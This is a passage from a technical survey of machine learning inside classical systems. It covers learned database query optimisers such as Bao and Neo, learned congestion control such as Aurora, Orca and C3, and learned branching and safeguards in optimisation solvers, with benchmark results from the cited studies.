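How long a plan takes depends heavily on how many rows each step produces, which the optimiser must estimate before the query runs. Suppose a table lists 1 million films, and a query selects those made in France with French dialogue. One film in 100 was made in France, and one in 100 has French dialogue. The optimiser multiplies the two fractions, as if the conditions were independent, and estimates 100 rows. But nearly all the films made in France have French dialogue, so about 10,000 rows match.

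The query then joins these films to a table of reviews. A loop join looks up the reviews of each film separately, which takes 1 millisecond per film, while a hash join reads the whole review table once, which takes 2 seconds. The optimiser estimates that the loop join will take 0.1 seconds and chooses it, but it takes 10 seconds.

Real optimisers often make this mistake. Tian cites a study that found large errors in the row estimates of every database it tested. These errors far outweighed any flaws in the cost formulas.

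### Neo and Balsa: a network builds the plan

Neo, published in 2019, is designed to replace the existing query optimiser. According to *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2023), a neural network estimates from a partial plan how long the finished query would run. A search uses these estimates to build the plan from the bottom up, adding one join at a time. Neo uses the existing optimiser only at the beginning, as a source of example plans, and then learns from the measured running times of its own plans.

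Balsa, from 2022, has the same architecture but is trained differently. It learns first from a database's cost estimates, which are quick to obtain, and then from real running times. It also stops any query that exceeds a time limit, because one very slow plan could otherwise hold up training for hours.

A replacement design such as Neo can produce any valid plan, including plans that the existing optimiser would never consider, but it has to learn from experience what engineers have built into optimisers over decades. Neo also needs retraining when the data or the table structure changes.

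### Bao: a network chooses among the optimiser's plans

Some of the people behind Neo then built a hybrid. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020), in *Bao*, kept the existing optimiser and steered it with hints, which are switches that forbid certain operations. In the film example, a hint that forbids loop joins would cut the join from 10 seconds to 2. The same hint can also do harm. On a set of standard test queries, it made one query three times as fast and another almost 50 times as slow, so the system has to choose hints for each query separately:

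1. The optimiser produces a plan for each of 48 sets of hints. Each set permits some join methods and some ways of reading tables, and forbids the others.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan would run. Its inputs are the types of operation, the optimiser's estimates of rows and cost, and the share of each table already in memory.
3. The database runs one of the plans, normally the one with the shortest predicted time.
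4. Bao records the plan and its measured time. After every 100 queries, it retrains the network on the latest 2,000 records.

Bao learns only from the plans it runs, so it must sometimes try a plan that does not look best. It does this with Thompson sampling. Each retraining uses a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, so the network's errors differ each time, and Bao may try a plan that the previous network underrated.

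Bao learns quickly because it chooses among only 48 plans, regardless of how many tables the query joins. If it could combine pieces of different plans, it would have about 48 × 2¹⁰, or 49,152, choices for a query with ten tables. Marcus and colleagues tried this but could not get the network to converge.

They ran 5,000 queries on a film database, adding new types of query over time. On one cloud machine, the total time fell from over six hours with PostgreSQL's optimiser to just over three with Bao, and the cost fell from $4.60 to $2.20, including the graphics processor used for training. Bao matched PostgreSQL within an hour and overtook it within two. Against the optimiser of a commercial database, the saving was only about 20%. Bao needed up to 210 milliseconds to plan a query, compared with at most 140 for PostgreSQL. This hardly matters for a query that runs for a minute, but it makes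 Bao unsuitable for one that should take a few milliseconds.

A regression is a query that becomes slower after a change. To count regressions, the team trained Bao on the film queries, leaving out the 113 in the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), a standard test on the same database. They then froze the network and ran those 113. Three ran slower than with PostgreSQL's own plan, each by less than 3 seconds, while ten ran more than 20 seconds faster. For every query, at least one set of hints beat PostgreSQL's plan, so choosing the best hints each time would have avoided all three regressions.

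Marcus and colleagues also added a set of hints that led to plans 100 times slower than the best. Bao chose it only once, because its network predicts a plan's speed from its operations and had learned that plans of this kind are slow.

When the mix of queries stayed the same, Neo overtook PostgreSQL after 24 hours and overtook Bao after 65, because it could find plans that no set of hints produces. When the mix changed over time, Neo took 42 hours to overtake PostgreSQL and still trailed Bao when the experiment ended after 72 hours. Replacing the optimiser therefore worked better than steering it only when the workload was stable and there were days for training.

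### Later tests against PostgreSQL

Later tests were less favourable to both designs. Lehmann and colleagues compared Neo, Bao, Balsa and two other learned optimisers under identical conditions, with PostgreSQL given more memory than its defaults allow. They also varied how closely the test queries resembled the training queries. JOB has 33 templates, each with several variants that join the same tables but filter them differently. If variants of one template appear in both training and testing, a network can reuse a plan it has already learned.

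PostgreSQL generally performed best. In the easiest test, where the training set contained variants of every template, PostgreSQL and Bao each took around 30 seconds to run the test queries, but Bao spent 8.5 seconds longer on planning. Neo took 93 seconds and Balsa took 134. On JOB, Bao trained for about 2 hours, Neo for 20 to 40 hours and Balsa for 40 to 85 hours, so longer training did not produce better plans.

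Data growth also made Bao perform worse on some queries. Lehmann and colleagues trained one version of Bao on a database with half of the films removed and another on the full database, then ran both on the full one. One query took 8.4 seconds with the first version and 0.35 with the second, although PostgreSQL had updated its statistics and Bao's inputs reflected them. The larger row counts were outside the first version's training distribution. A few queries were faster with the first version, by a factor of up to 1.9.

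*RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used the hardest kind of test, with 26 JOB queries from templates that never appeared in training. Balsa failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15 of them (57.7%). *RELOAD* also counted a query as a failure if it stayed slower than PostgreSQL throughout training, or became faster and then slower again, allowing for normal variation in running times. By this count, Balsa failed on 16 queries and Bao on 22. Balsa matched PostgreSQL's total time after 5.3 hours, but Bao never did.

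This is evidence that steering is not always the safer design. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap between Bao's 2020 results and the later ones. In 2020, Bao had learned from thousands of different queries before it was tested on JOB. Lee and colleagues trained it on 87 queries, and Lehmann and colleagues used only the JOB queries outside each test set.

RELOAD changes Balsa's training in two ways. It starts the network from weights that adapt quickly to groups of similar queries, and it replays records that are recent or that the network predicted badly. With RELOAD, Balsa's failures fell from 16 to 9 of the 26 queries, and although a third still counted as failures, the 26 together took 0.64 times as long as with PostgreSQL. On TPC-DS, a benchmark modelled on retail data, the total time was 1.02 times PostgreSQL's.

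### Gains and losses on Spark

Spark SQL spreads a query over many machines and runs it in stages. Between stages, it can switch join methods based on how many rows have actually arrived. *LQRS* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares this default behaviour with two learned steering methods that compete with the team's own system, also called LQRS. Lero gives the optimiser several different row estimates and uses a learned comparison to choose among the resulting plans. AutoSteer looks for optimisation rules that a query runs faster without. The table gives the total time for each benchmark in seconds.

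| System | JOB | Extended JOB | STACK | TPC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark default | 5,821 | 694 | 13,149 | 2,954 |
| Lero | 33,212 | 753 | 4,232 | 2,625 |
| AutoSteer | 7,793 | 903 | 13,026 | 3,010 |
| Reordering rule without learning | 3,124 | 651 | 7,934 | 4,896 |
| LQRS | 3,070 | 556 | 3,504 | 2,471 |

Lero was more than three times as fast as the default on STACK, which uses data from question-and-answer websites, but took almost six times as long on JOB. Planning took about 30,100 of the 33,212 seconds on JOB, because Lero generates and compares many plans before running any of them. JOB queries join up to 17 tables, so they have a great many possible plans. The average JOB query took 294 seconds, close to the 300-second limit at which He and colleagues stopped a query, so the true total may be higher. AutoSteer was slower than the default on three benchmarks and about 1% faster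 on the fourth.

LQRS avoids the estimation problem by postponing some decisions. Between stages, a network receives the real number of rows and can move a table forward in the join order, up to three times per query. In one STACK query, a table turned out to contain a single row. LQRS joined it earlier, and the query took 15 seconds instead of 34. In the film example, this would mean counting the 10,000 films before choosing the join method.

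The rule without learning also reorders joins between stages. It came within 2% of LQRS on JOB but was much slower than the default on TPC-H, a business benchmark. Much of the gain on JOB therefore seems to come from the real row counts, while the learned part seems mainly to have prevented slowdowns elsewhere. LQRS also had regressions. In one JOB query, it moved the wrong table forward and nearly tripled the data Spark sent between machines.

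Burlakov, Rybakina and colleagues (2026), in *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection*, use a learned router only to pick which search method looks for the join order, and PostgreSQL does the rest. PostgreSQL's own rule for picking the method depends only on the number of tables, but the faster method can differ between queries of the same size. On one JOB query that joins 14 tables, randomised search took 18.1 seconds and systematic search took 10.2. On another 14-table JOB query, randomised search was faster, at 0.99 seconds against 1.34.

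The router samples a few random join orders, which takes at most 0.06 milliseconds, and uses the spread of their estimated costs to assign the query to a group of similar training queries. It overrides PostgreSQL's rule only if one method clearly had the lowest total time in that group and the group covers several templates. The average time fell by 12.3% on JOB and 8.5% on a larger set of film queries, and stayed within 3% of the default on 29 deliberately difficult queries. These gains are smaller than Bao's in 2020, but falling back to PostgreSQL's rule limits the losses. The test queries were a random fifth of each set, so variants of a test query's template could appear in training, which makes the test easier than that of Lee and colleagues.

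### What companies deploy

Tian writes that companies still hesitate to use learned optimisers in production because engineers must be able to explain and debug a plan, models trained on old queries may cause regressions on new ones, and training is expensive. The aim of optimisers has also shifted from finding the best plan to avoiding very bad ones. Tian contrasts a "pacemaker approach", in which machine learning improves the existing optimiser, with a "heart transplant approach", in which a learned model replaces it, and considers the first often more feasible.

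The industrial examples in Tian's account use learning to adjust an existing optimiser. One feature of Microsoft's SQL Server addresses the mistake in the film example by comparing the estimated number of rows with the actual number after a query has run. If they differ, the feature makes the optimiser assume in later runs that the query's conditions are partly or fully correlated instead of independent. Another feature learns how many processor cores a repeated query should use. Google's BigQuery uses the history of earlier queries to make decisions such as which joins to do sooner.

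QO-Advisor brings Bao's idea to SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for very large data jobs. According to Tian, its builders had to add several safeguards:

- It makes small changes to a plan. Yi, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization*, specify that each alternative differs from the default by a single optimiser rule.
- It keeps the cost of experiments down by choosing which changes to try.
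- A validation model checks a change before it goes into use, to prevent regressions.

After deployment, SQL Server stores the plans and running times of past queries, and if a query becomes slower after its plan changes, SQL Server can return to the last plan that worked well. This safeguard relies on measured running times, so users experience some slow runs before it takes effect.

Yi and colleagues describe a stricter method, which QO-Advisor and AutoSteer both use in production. The system runs the alternative plan offline and adopts it only if it is faster than the default. No query then becomes slower, provided that the data do not shift and the plan performs in production as it did in the test. The second condition can fail on a busy system. Tian points out that concurrent queries compete for resources, so a plan that is fastest by itself may not be fastest when other queries are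 running.

Testing is worthwhile only if queries recur. Suppose a query takes 60 seconds and runs once a day. A test of an alternative can stop after 60 seconds, because by then the alternative can't be faster. If it finishes in 40 seconds, it saves 20 seconds a day, which makes up for the time spent on the test in two days. More than 60% of the work in SCOPE recurs, and over half of the queries on Amazon's Redshift databases repeat within a day.

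LimeQO, a system by Yi and colleagues, chooses which combinations of query and hints to test. It arranges the running times in a table with a row for each query and a column for each set of hints, and estimates the missing entries from the known ones. If query A takes 2 seconds with the first set and 4 with the second, and query B takes 3 seconds with the first, then B probably takes about 6 with the second, and LimeQO can postpone that test. The full method combines several such patterns. After 1.5 hours of testing, it had cut a 3-hour workload to 1.5 hours, whereas testing every combination would have taken more than ten days. A new query runs with the default plan until a test finds a better one.

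### How a sender sets its window

A computer that sends a file over the internet makes a similar choice many times a second. It decides how much data to have in transit before the receiver confirms arrival, an amount called the congestion window. A sender transmits about one window per round trip, so its rate is the window divided by the round-trip time.

A link that carries 100 megabits per second, with a round trip of 80 milliseconds when no other data are waiting, holds 100 million × 0.08 = 8 million bits, or 1 megabyte, in transit. With a window of half a megabyte, the sender uses half of the link's capacity. With a window of 2 megabytes, it fills the link and leaves 1 megabyte waiting in a queue, so the round trip takes 160 milliseconds and the file arrives no sooner than with a 1-megabyte window. If the queue has no room for the extra megabyte, packets get lost.

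The sender does not know the capacity of the link or how many others share it. Cubic, a widely used classical algorithm, enlarges the window until packets are lost and then cuts it. This tends to fill queues, and Cubic also slows down when packets are lost for reasons other than congestion, such as poor radio reception. BBR, another classical algorithm, estimates the link's capacity and its round-trip time when empty, and sets its rate from the two.

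### Aurora: a network sets the rate

Aurora, a design from 2019, replaces these rules with a small neural network. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project, reproduced it in a simplified simulator. The network takes 30 numbers as input: for each of the last ten measuring periods, the trend in delay, the delay relative to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of data sent to data delivered. It returns a number a between −1 and 1, which changes the sending rate x as follows:

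xₜ = xₜ₋₁(1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0, and xₜ = xₜ₋₁/(1 − 0.025a) if a < 0.

The rate can therefore rise by at most 2.5% per period, and doubling it takes about 28 periods. The reward in training is

10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss.

On a simulated link whose capacity switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second, Aurora used 93.8% of the capacity and Cubic 65.5%.

This reward does not account for other senders, and Aurora trained alone on its link. When it shared a link with Cubic, its throughput was 9.5 times Cubic's. Most of this gap probably comes from Cubic's poor performance on the simulated links, because Cubic's throughput was on average only about a quarter lower than when it ran alone. A version retrained with four times the penalty on packet loss had 5.2 times Cubic's throughput and reduced Cubic's by 12% on average. Results from such a simple simulator are weak evidence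 about real networks, but Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, also found in earlier tests that Aurora did poorly when several flows competed.

### Orca: a multiplier on Cubic's window

Orca keeps Cubic and adds a learned adjustment. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula:

window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window,

where a, between −1 and 1, is again the output of a neural network. Cubic reacts to every confirmation that arrives, and the network steps in at longer intervals. With a = 0, Cubic's window stays as it is. With a = −0.5 it halves, and at the extremes it shrinks to a quarter or grows fourfold.

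This resembles the bounded corrections that residual RL adds to a controller, but the bound is loose. Suppose Cubic has found the ideal window of 1 megabyte on the example link. The neural network can cut it to 0.25 megabytes, which leaves three quarters of the link idle. It can also raise it to 4 megabytes, which quadruples the round-trip time if the queue has room and loses packets if it does not. Cubic cannot reject either change.

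Yang and colleagues found such failures in tests. When they added random errors of up to 5% to Orca's delay measurements, it sometimes kept a small window even though the delay was low and the link had spare capacity. In a test without added errors, Cubic's window was above 100 packets, but Orca's neural network repeatedly cut it to below 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time. They attribute this to states that did not occur in Orca's training. A rule that blocked cuts while the delay was low would have prevented the second failure, but Orca has none.

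### Training with worst-case certificates

C3, which Yang and colleagues built on Orca, trains the controller with rules that an engineer writes, for example that it must not enlarge the window while the queueing delay is high. For each rule, a verifier calculates bounds on the network's output across all the inputs the rule covers, instead of testing individual inputs.

The calculation represents a range of inputs by its centre c and half-width e. A layer of the network that multiplies its input by a matrix M turns this range into one with centre Mc and half-width |M|e, where |M| contains the absolute values of M's entries. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that contains every possible output.

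In a minimal example, the network is a = 0.8 − 1.5d, where d measures the queueing delay, and the rule forbids a positive a when d is between 0.4 and 0.6. This input range has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.1, so the output range has centre 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05 and half-width 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The rule fails because a can be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.20. If training lowers the 0.8 to 0.6, the range becomes −0.30 to 0, which proves that the rule holds for every delay in the interval. Such a proof is called a certificate.

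C3 measures how far the output range extends beyond the permitted one, 0.20 in the example. A verifier that reported only success or failure would give little guidance for training, because an untrained network nearly always fails. C3 combines the distance with Orca's ordinary reward, so training improves both average and worst-case performance.

C3 cut 95th-percentile queueing delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, with similar use of the link, and by up to 84% compared with Cubic. Yang and colleagues trained a version of C3 with a rule about measurement errors, and it was much less sensitive to those errors than Orca was.

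The certificates cover large parts of the range of possible inputs but not all of it, and they concern the neural network's response to a given measurement, not the resulting traffic. A certified controller will not enlarge its window when it measures a long queue, but the certificate does not guarantee how fast a file will arrive or how much capacity other senders will get. The verifier may also reject a neural network that satisfies the rule, because the calculated range of outputs can be wider than the true one. C3's guarantee therefore differs from a proven worst-case ratio, which limits an algorithm's total loss.

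### Learned controllers against Cubic and BBR

Mazilu and colleagues compared three controllers trained with RL (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with Cubic and BBRv3. Sage learned from recordings of classical algorithms, and Astraea's reward includes fairness between senders. They also tested PCC Vivace, which uses a formula to adjust its sending rate as it learns from its own measurements. They left out Aurora because of its earlier results.

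The team emulated the networks on one computer, ran each experiment five times and used the trained models that the designers had published. They analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours. In the fairness tests, two flows of the same kind shared a link of 100 megabits per second. The second flow started when the first had completed a quarter of its run, and the team compared their throughput over the last 500 round trips. They repeated this for different round-trip times and for queues that could hold 0.2, 1 and 4 times as much data as the link.

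With the middle queue size, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other, while plain Cubic flows shared the link much more evenly. With the large queue, Orca was fairer than Cubic at some round-trip times and less fair at the rest. Orca's designers had argued that Cubic's way of raising and cutting the window would make Orca fair as well. These results suggest that the multiplier can undo that fairness, much as a learned correction can undo the stability of a controller it leaves unchanged.

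Astraea was fair at round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds, its training range, and became less fair from 160 to 200. Mazilu and colleagues also found that Astraea's published code configured the test links to divide capacity equally between flows, which makes any controller look fairer. Sage was fair in most tests, but its results varied more with the smallest queue, which its training had not included. Vivace was about as fair as Cubic. Of the classical algorithms, Cubic was slow to reach an even split with the large queue, and BBR was clearly unfair there because the second flow sometimes stopped its initial acceleration too early and never reached its share.

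In steady conditions, the RL controllers could fill the available capacity, largely kept delays low, and coped well with packet loss not caused by congestion. But all the learned controllers underperformed when capacity and delay changed during the transfer. When the round-trip time of the empty link fluctuated, the RL controllers used less of the available capacity than Cubic and BBR.

One likely cause is that the sender can't distinguish a longer route from a longer queue, since both increase the delay it measures. If the data move to a route that doubles the round-trip time from 40 to 80 milliseconds, the link in the earlier example holds 1 megabyte instead of half a megabyte, and the sender should double its window. But a controller that compares the delay with the lowest it has recorded measures the same doubling that a full queue would cause, so a policy that has learned to keep queues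 short will cut the window instead.

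## Learning inside a solver that keeps its proof

An optimisation solver has to return an answer and prove how close it is to the best possible answer. Learning can speed up the search without weakening the proof, as long as the classical part of the solver still computes everything the proof depends on.

### How branch and bound proves an answer

Suppose a delivery company wants the cheapest set of depots that serves all its customers. Each depot is either open (1) or closed (0), so 50 depots allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one.

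Branch and bound, the standard method for such integer problems, first solves a relaxation in which a depot can be, say, 0.4 open. Suppose the relaxed problem has a minimum cost of 96. Every real plan also satisfies the relaxed problem, so 96 is a lower bound on the cost of any plan. The solver then picks a depot with a fractional value, depot A, and splits the problem into two branches, one with A closed and one with A open. The minimum relaxed cost is 100 with A closed and 103 with A open. Every plan belongs to one of these branches, so the lower bound rises to 100.

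Any plan that satisfies all the constraints gives an upper bound on the optimal cost. If the lower bound is 100 and the solver has found a plan that costs 105, that plan costs at most 5% more than the best one. The solver keeps splitting and drops every branch whose relaxed cost is at least 105. When no branch is left, it has proved that its best plan is optimal.

A learned component can choose which variable the solver splits on, which branch it explores next and which cuts it adds. A cut is an inequality that every whole-number plan satisfies but the current fractional solution violates, so it can raise the lower bound without excluding a plan. A bad choice makes the search longer, but the branches still cover every plan and the cuts are still valid.

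*MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) enforces this boundary in software. A language model writes code for choosing cuts and branches, and SCIP, an open-source solver, calls the code only for those two decisions. The code can select only cuts that SCIP has generated, and each branch must be legal. The search for better programs discards any that break these rules or fail to reach a proven optimum on any training problem. The surviving programs were competitive with other branching rules in several of the settings tested.

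A learned policy can even replace part of the proof machinery in some rounds. *Accelerating Cutting-Plane Algorithms via Reinforcement Learning Surrogates* (Mana, Acero and colleagues, 2023) starts from a method that alternates between a hard integer problem, which proposes a plan and supplies the lower bound, and easier subproblems, which turn the plan into a new cut. In randomly chosen rounds, a policy trained by RL proposed the plan instead. The cuts are valid whatever plan they come from, and the integer problem is still solved in the other rounds to supply the bound. The method converged up to 45% faster on average than modern alternatives.

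### Fixing variables loses the proof

Suppose a network predicts that depot A should be open, and the company fixes it open permanently. The solver then searches only the branch with a lower bound of 103. If the best plan there costs 104, the solver reports that plan as optimal, but it is proved optimal only for the reduced problem, because the discarded branch may contain a plan that costs 100. For the original problem, the company has proved only that its plan costs at most 4% more than the best one, and searching the reduced problem further cannot tighten that guarantee.

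A softer version, known as predict-and-search, lets the solver change a limited number of the predicted values. If x̂ is the predicted plan, the solver adds the constraint

Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ Δ,

which defines a trust region around the prediction. The solver's lower bound then covers only plans inside this region. To keep the full proof, the solver can treat the region as one branch and the condition Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≥ Δ + 1 as the other, and search the first branch first. It can also take the predicted plan as a trial solution, check it against the constraints and continue on the full problem.

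Many recent methods give up the proof to find good solutions sooner. In *Constraint Matters* (2025), a network shrinks the problem before a conventional solver works on it. On two families of graph problems, the method found better solutions than the commercial solver Gurobi found in an hour.

A restricted problem may also have no solution. If the company needs at least three open depots but the network predicts one and Δ = 1, the trust region contains no feasible plan. *Apollo-MILP* (2025) fixes only the variables on which the network's prediction and a solver's search of the trust region agree. Its guarantee that the reduced problem has a solution holds only if the trust region contains one.

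This failure also occurs in practice. *ML-Guided Primal Heuristics for Mixed Binary Quadratic Programs* (2026) tested learned trial solutions with Gurobi on four benchmarks. One learned method found no feasible solution for some problems in three of the benchmarks. An extended version that combined two training losses found good solutions fastest on all four, although plain Gurobi ended with a slightly better solution on one. A company that needs a plan by a deadline should therefore run an unrestricted solver alongside the restricted one.

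### Smaller trees, slower solves

Most learned branching methods imitate a rule called strong branching. For each fractional variable, the solver tries both branches and multiplies the two rises in the relaxed cost. Splitting on depot A raises the cost from 96 to 100 in one branch and 103 in the other, which gives a score of 4 × 7 = 28. If splitting on depot B raises it to 97 and 104, the score is 1 × 8 = 8, and the solver splits on A. Strong branching gives small search trees but requires solving two relaxations for every candidate. Pseudocost branching takes less computation because it estimates the rises from earlier splits on the same variable. SCIP's default rule uses strong branching until a variable has enough history, then switches to pseudocosts.

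In 2019 Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which variable strong branching would choose, and on a graphics processor it was faster than SCIP's default branching rule. A year later, Gupta and colleagues found that the default was faster when the same network ran on an ordinary processor. *SeaPearl* (Chalumeau, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) traced similar overhead in a related type of solver to the slow link between the solver and its learning software. The paper introduced a new solver built to remove that link, though it was not yet competitive with industrial solvers.

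In *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026) replaced the network's 64,000 parameters with formulas of about 300 to 2,000 terms. They ran every rule on 20 problems with five random seeds each and a one-hour limit per run. The table gives the number of runs solved out of 100 and the average time for the largest problems, counting unsolved runs as an hour.

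| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Facility location | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP default | 65, 1,281 s | 100, 137 s | 95, 633 s | 41, 1,173 s |
| Sparse formula | 67, 1,205 s | 100, 103 s | 95, 561 s | 40, 500 s |
| Graph network, ordinary processor | 19, 3,250 s | 100, 160 s | 94, 717 s | 20, 1,982 s |
| Graph network, graphics processor | 63, 1,515 s | 100, 120 s | 95, 640 s | 20, 1,818 s |

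The graph network chose better branches than a sparse formula but took too long to choose them. On small set-covering problems, it matched strong branching's choice 62% of the time, against 58% for the formula. On medium ones, its search trees had 1,932 nodes against the formula's 2,337, but on an ordinary processor it took 125 seconds against the formula's 40. If solving a subproblem takes 20 milliseconds and calling the network takes another 30, the network has to shrink the tree by more than 60% to save any time.

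Part of the gap on large problems arises because the sparse formulas in the table were trained on large problems and the network only on small ones. Some of SCIP's features were switched off in the tests, as in most studies of learned branching, so the gains over SCIP's default settings may differ.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, trained one network to choose both the variable to split on and the next branch to explore, using the history of the search. The network explored the fewest nodes of any practical rule on all four problem families, but it was not always the fastest. On larger set-covering problems, it took 37 seconds and explored 403 nodes, while a classical pseudocost rule took 26 seconds and explored 667. On larger auction problems, it took 791 seconds, while a simpler graph network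 took 619 seconds despite exploring more than twice as many nodes. It was the fastest on the other two families, by 10% and 17%.

Butkeraites (2026), in *Can a Language Model Write the Weights?*, had a language model write the weights of small branching networks by hand, run the experiments and write the paper. The networks scheduled bus drivers in Atlanta, using the city's real timetable and invented labour rules. On 32 new schedules they took 0.63 times as long as SCIP's default. But SCIP's own pseudocost rule, which involves no learning, did equally well, so the gain came from skipping strong branching rather than from the weights.

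Learned scores can save time only in the steps they affect. When Butkeraites used the same method to speed up vehicle routing, it gave no material gain, because an exact step that the network did not affect took most of the time.

### Larger and unfamiliar problems

A learned branching rule can do well on problems like those it was trained on and poorly on larger ones. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) compared several rules trained by RL with SCIP. An earlier RL method took 1.8 seconds on independent-set problems of the training size, where SCIP took 2.4, but 1,863 seconds on larger ones, where SCIP took 90. The study's own RL method was faster than SCIP on three of the four families of larger problems, but on the fourth, knapsack problems, it took 109 seconds and SCIP took 22.

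According to the study, this happens because the RL networks predict the size of the search tree below a split, and the trees in larger problems are far bigger than any in training. A network that imitates strong branching only has to predict which variable to choose. Imitation held up better, but it too was slower than SCIP on the larger knapsack problems, taking 44 seconds.

Changing the type of problem has a similar effect. One network from Butkeraites's study solved independent-set problems in 37% of the time SCIP took with its default settings. On 39 varied problems from MIPLIB, a standard public collection, the network solved 19 and SCIP solved 24.

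These weaknesses help explain why solvers have been slow to adopt learned rules. The review *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) reports that no major solver, including CPLEX, Gurobi and SCIP, used learned branching, node selection or cut selection by default. It recommends falling back to the classical rule whenever the learned one is uncertain. This would guard only against slow solves, because the proof is valid with either rule.

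### Learning the solver's settings

A learned tuner can also work from outside the solver, choosing its settings before it starts. The proof still holds as long as the tuner doesn't change the settings that define a finished answer, such as the gap at which the solver may stop.

*Nominate-then-Adjudicate* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tunes 30 settings of the solver SCIP, which allow about 8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. A model trained on earlier runs shortlists ten of 1,000 stored configurations, and a language model then reads the problem's formulation and picks one. On 400 problems from four families, this cut total solver time by 69.6%, and 99% of the problems were solved faster than with the default settings.

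The 69.6% saving excludes the time the language model takes to answer. The problems took between 0.5 and 5 seconds with the default settings, so the saving on a 2-second problem is about 1.4 seconds, and a language-model call could easily take longer. In a separate test on 16 families, the shortlisting model's first choice saved 43.8%, and the language model raised this to 50.4%, an extra 0.13 seconds on a 2-second problem. On longer problems, the language model might save more time than it takes to answer, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this.

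*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a tuning agent for the solver COPT that runs candidate settings and measures them. If the default run finishes, the agent keeps the default unless another configuration is at least 1.02 times as fast. If the default run times out, the agent has no such fallback and can choose settings that leave a wider optimality gap than the default. Each trial may take up to twice as long as the default run, so tuning is worthwhile only when similar problems recur, as in offline testing of database queries.

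### A safeguard for iterative solvers

The second kind of solver improves a guess step by step. It suits convex problems, in which any point that no small change can improve is a global optimum. Gradient descent is one such method. It moves from x to

T(x) = x − s∇f(x),

where f is the objective and s the step size. A network can learn to take longer steps on a particular family of problems, but it may then move away from the solution on an unfamiliar one.

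Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, put a check around the learned step. It uses the residual ‖x − T(x)‖, the length of the classical step from x, which is zero only at a solution. The algorithm stores a reference value μ, initially the residual at the starting point, and a factor α slightly below 1. It then repeats four operations:

1. The network proposes a new point y.
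2. The solver computes the residual at y.
3. If the residual is at most αμ, the solver moves to y. Otherwise it takes the classical step from x to T(x).
4. If the residual at the new point is at most αμ, the solver lowers μ. The simplest rule sets μ equal to that residual.

Suppose the objective is ½x² and the step size is 0.5, so that T(x) = x/2 and the residual is |x|/2. At x = 8 the reference μ is 4, and with α = 0.9 the limit is 3.6. If the network proposes 1, the residual is 0.5, so the solver accepts the point and lowers μ to 0.5. If the network next proposes −3, the residual is 1.5, which is above the new limit of 0.45, so the solver rejects the point and takes the classical step from 1 to 0.5.

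Heaton and colleagues proved that the distance to the set of solutions tends to zero under four assumptions:

- The problem has a solution, and the solutions are exactly the points that T leaves unchanged.
- T is an averaged operator, meaning a weighted mix of staying put and a map that never moves two points further apart. Gradient descent on a smooth convex function qualifies if its step size is below 2/L, where L limits how fast the gradient changes.
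- The residual grows without limit far from the origin.
- If the test passes infinitely often, μ tends to zero. All five of the update rules they propose for μ satisfy this.

The proof has two cases. If the test passes only finitely often, the solver eventually takes only classical steps, which converge. If it passes infinitely often, the residuals of the accepted points shrink to zero, so these points approach the solutions, and the classical steps in between never increase the distance to the solutions. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, but it gives no limit on the number of steps.

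The learned methods reduced computation by several orders of magnitude on data like the training data. One test was to recover a signal of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. When the signals had twice as many non-zero entries as in training, the learned method diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, and the safeguard intervened at only three steps.

Another approach, described in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), is to restrict the network so that a convergence proof covers every step it can propose. In *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Song, Lin and Xu, 2025), a network chooses only the settings of gradient descent. On synthetic quadratic problems, this method came over 50% closer to the optimum than plain gradient descent. The paper's theorem proves that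 training converges, but it does not provide a guarantee for each new problem.

### When the safeguard rejects too much

Each rejected step wastes a network call and a test. Suppose a network call and a classical step each take one unit of time. In the algorithm above, an accepted step takes two units, and a rejected one takes three, because the solver must also compute the residual at the point it falls back to. If an accepted step makes as much progress as ten classical steps, the safeguarded method is faster than the classical one only if it accepts more than 20% of the proposals. If it rejects them all, it still converges, but takes three times as long as the classical method.

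Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, found that the safeguard of Heaton and colleagues stopped a learned method for training neural networks from diverging but slowed its early progress considerably. Their guard lets the learned and the classical method each take ten steps, then continues from whichever result has the lower loss. The learned method was faster for about 1,000 steps, then began to diverge, and the guard switched to the classical one.

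Vítků and colleagues estimated the loss for this test from a sample of the data, and on an unfamiliar dataset their guarded method also began to diverge after about 20,000 steps. They suspect that the difference between the two losses had become smaller than the sampling error, so the guard often chose the higher one. Their convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and an exact comparison of the losses.

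Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, argue against safeguards on the grounds that a check strict enough for the classical proof also brings the learned method's performance closer to that of the classical method. They propose instead estimating how often an unrestricted method converges.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every problem in a class. After k steps of size 1/L on a smooth convex function, gradient descent is within

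L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k)

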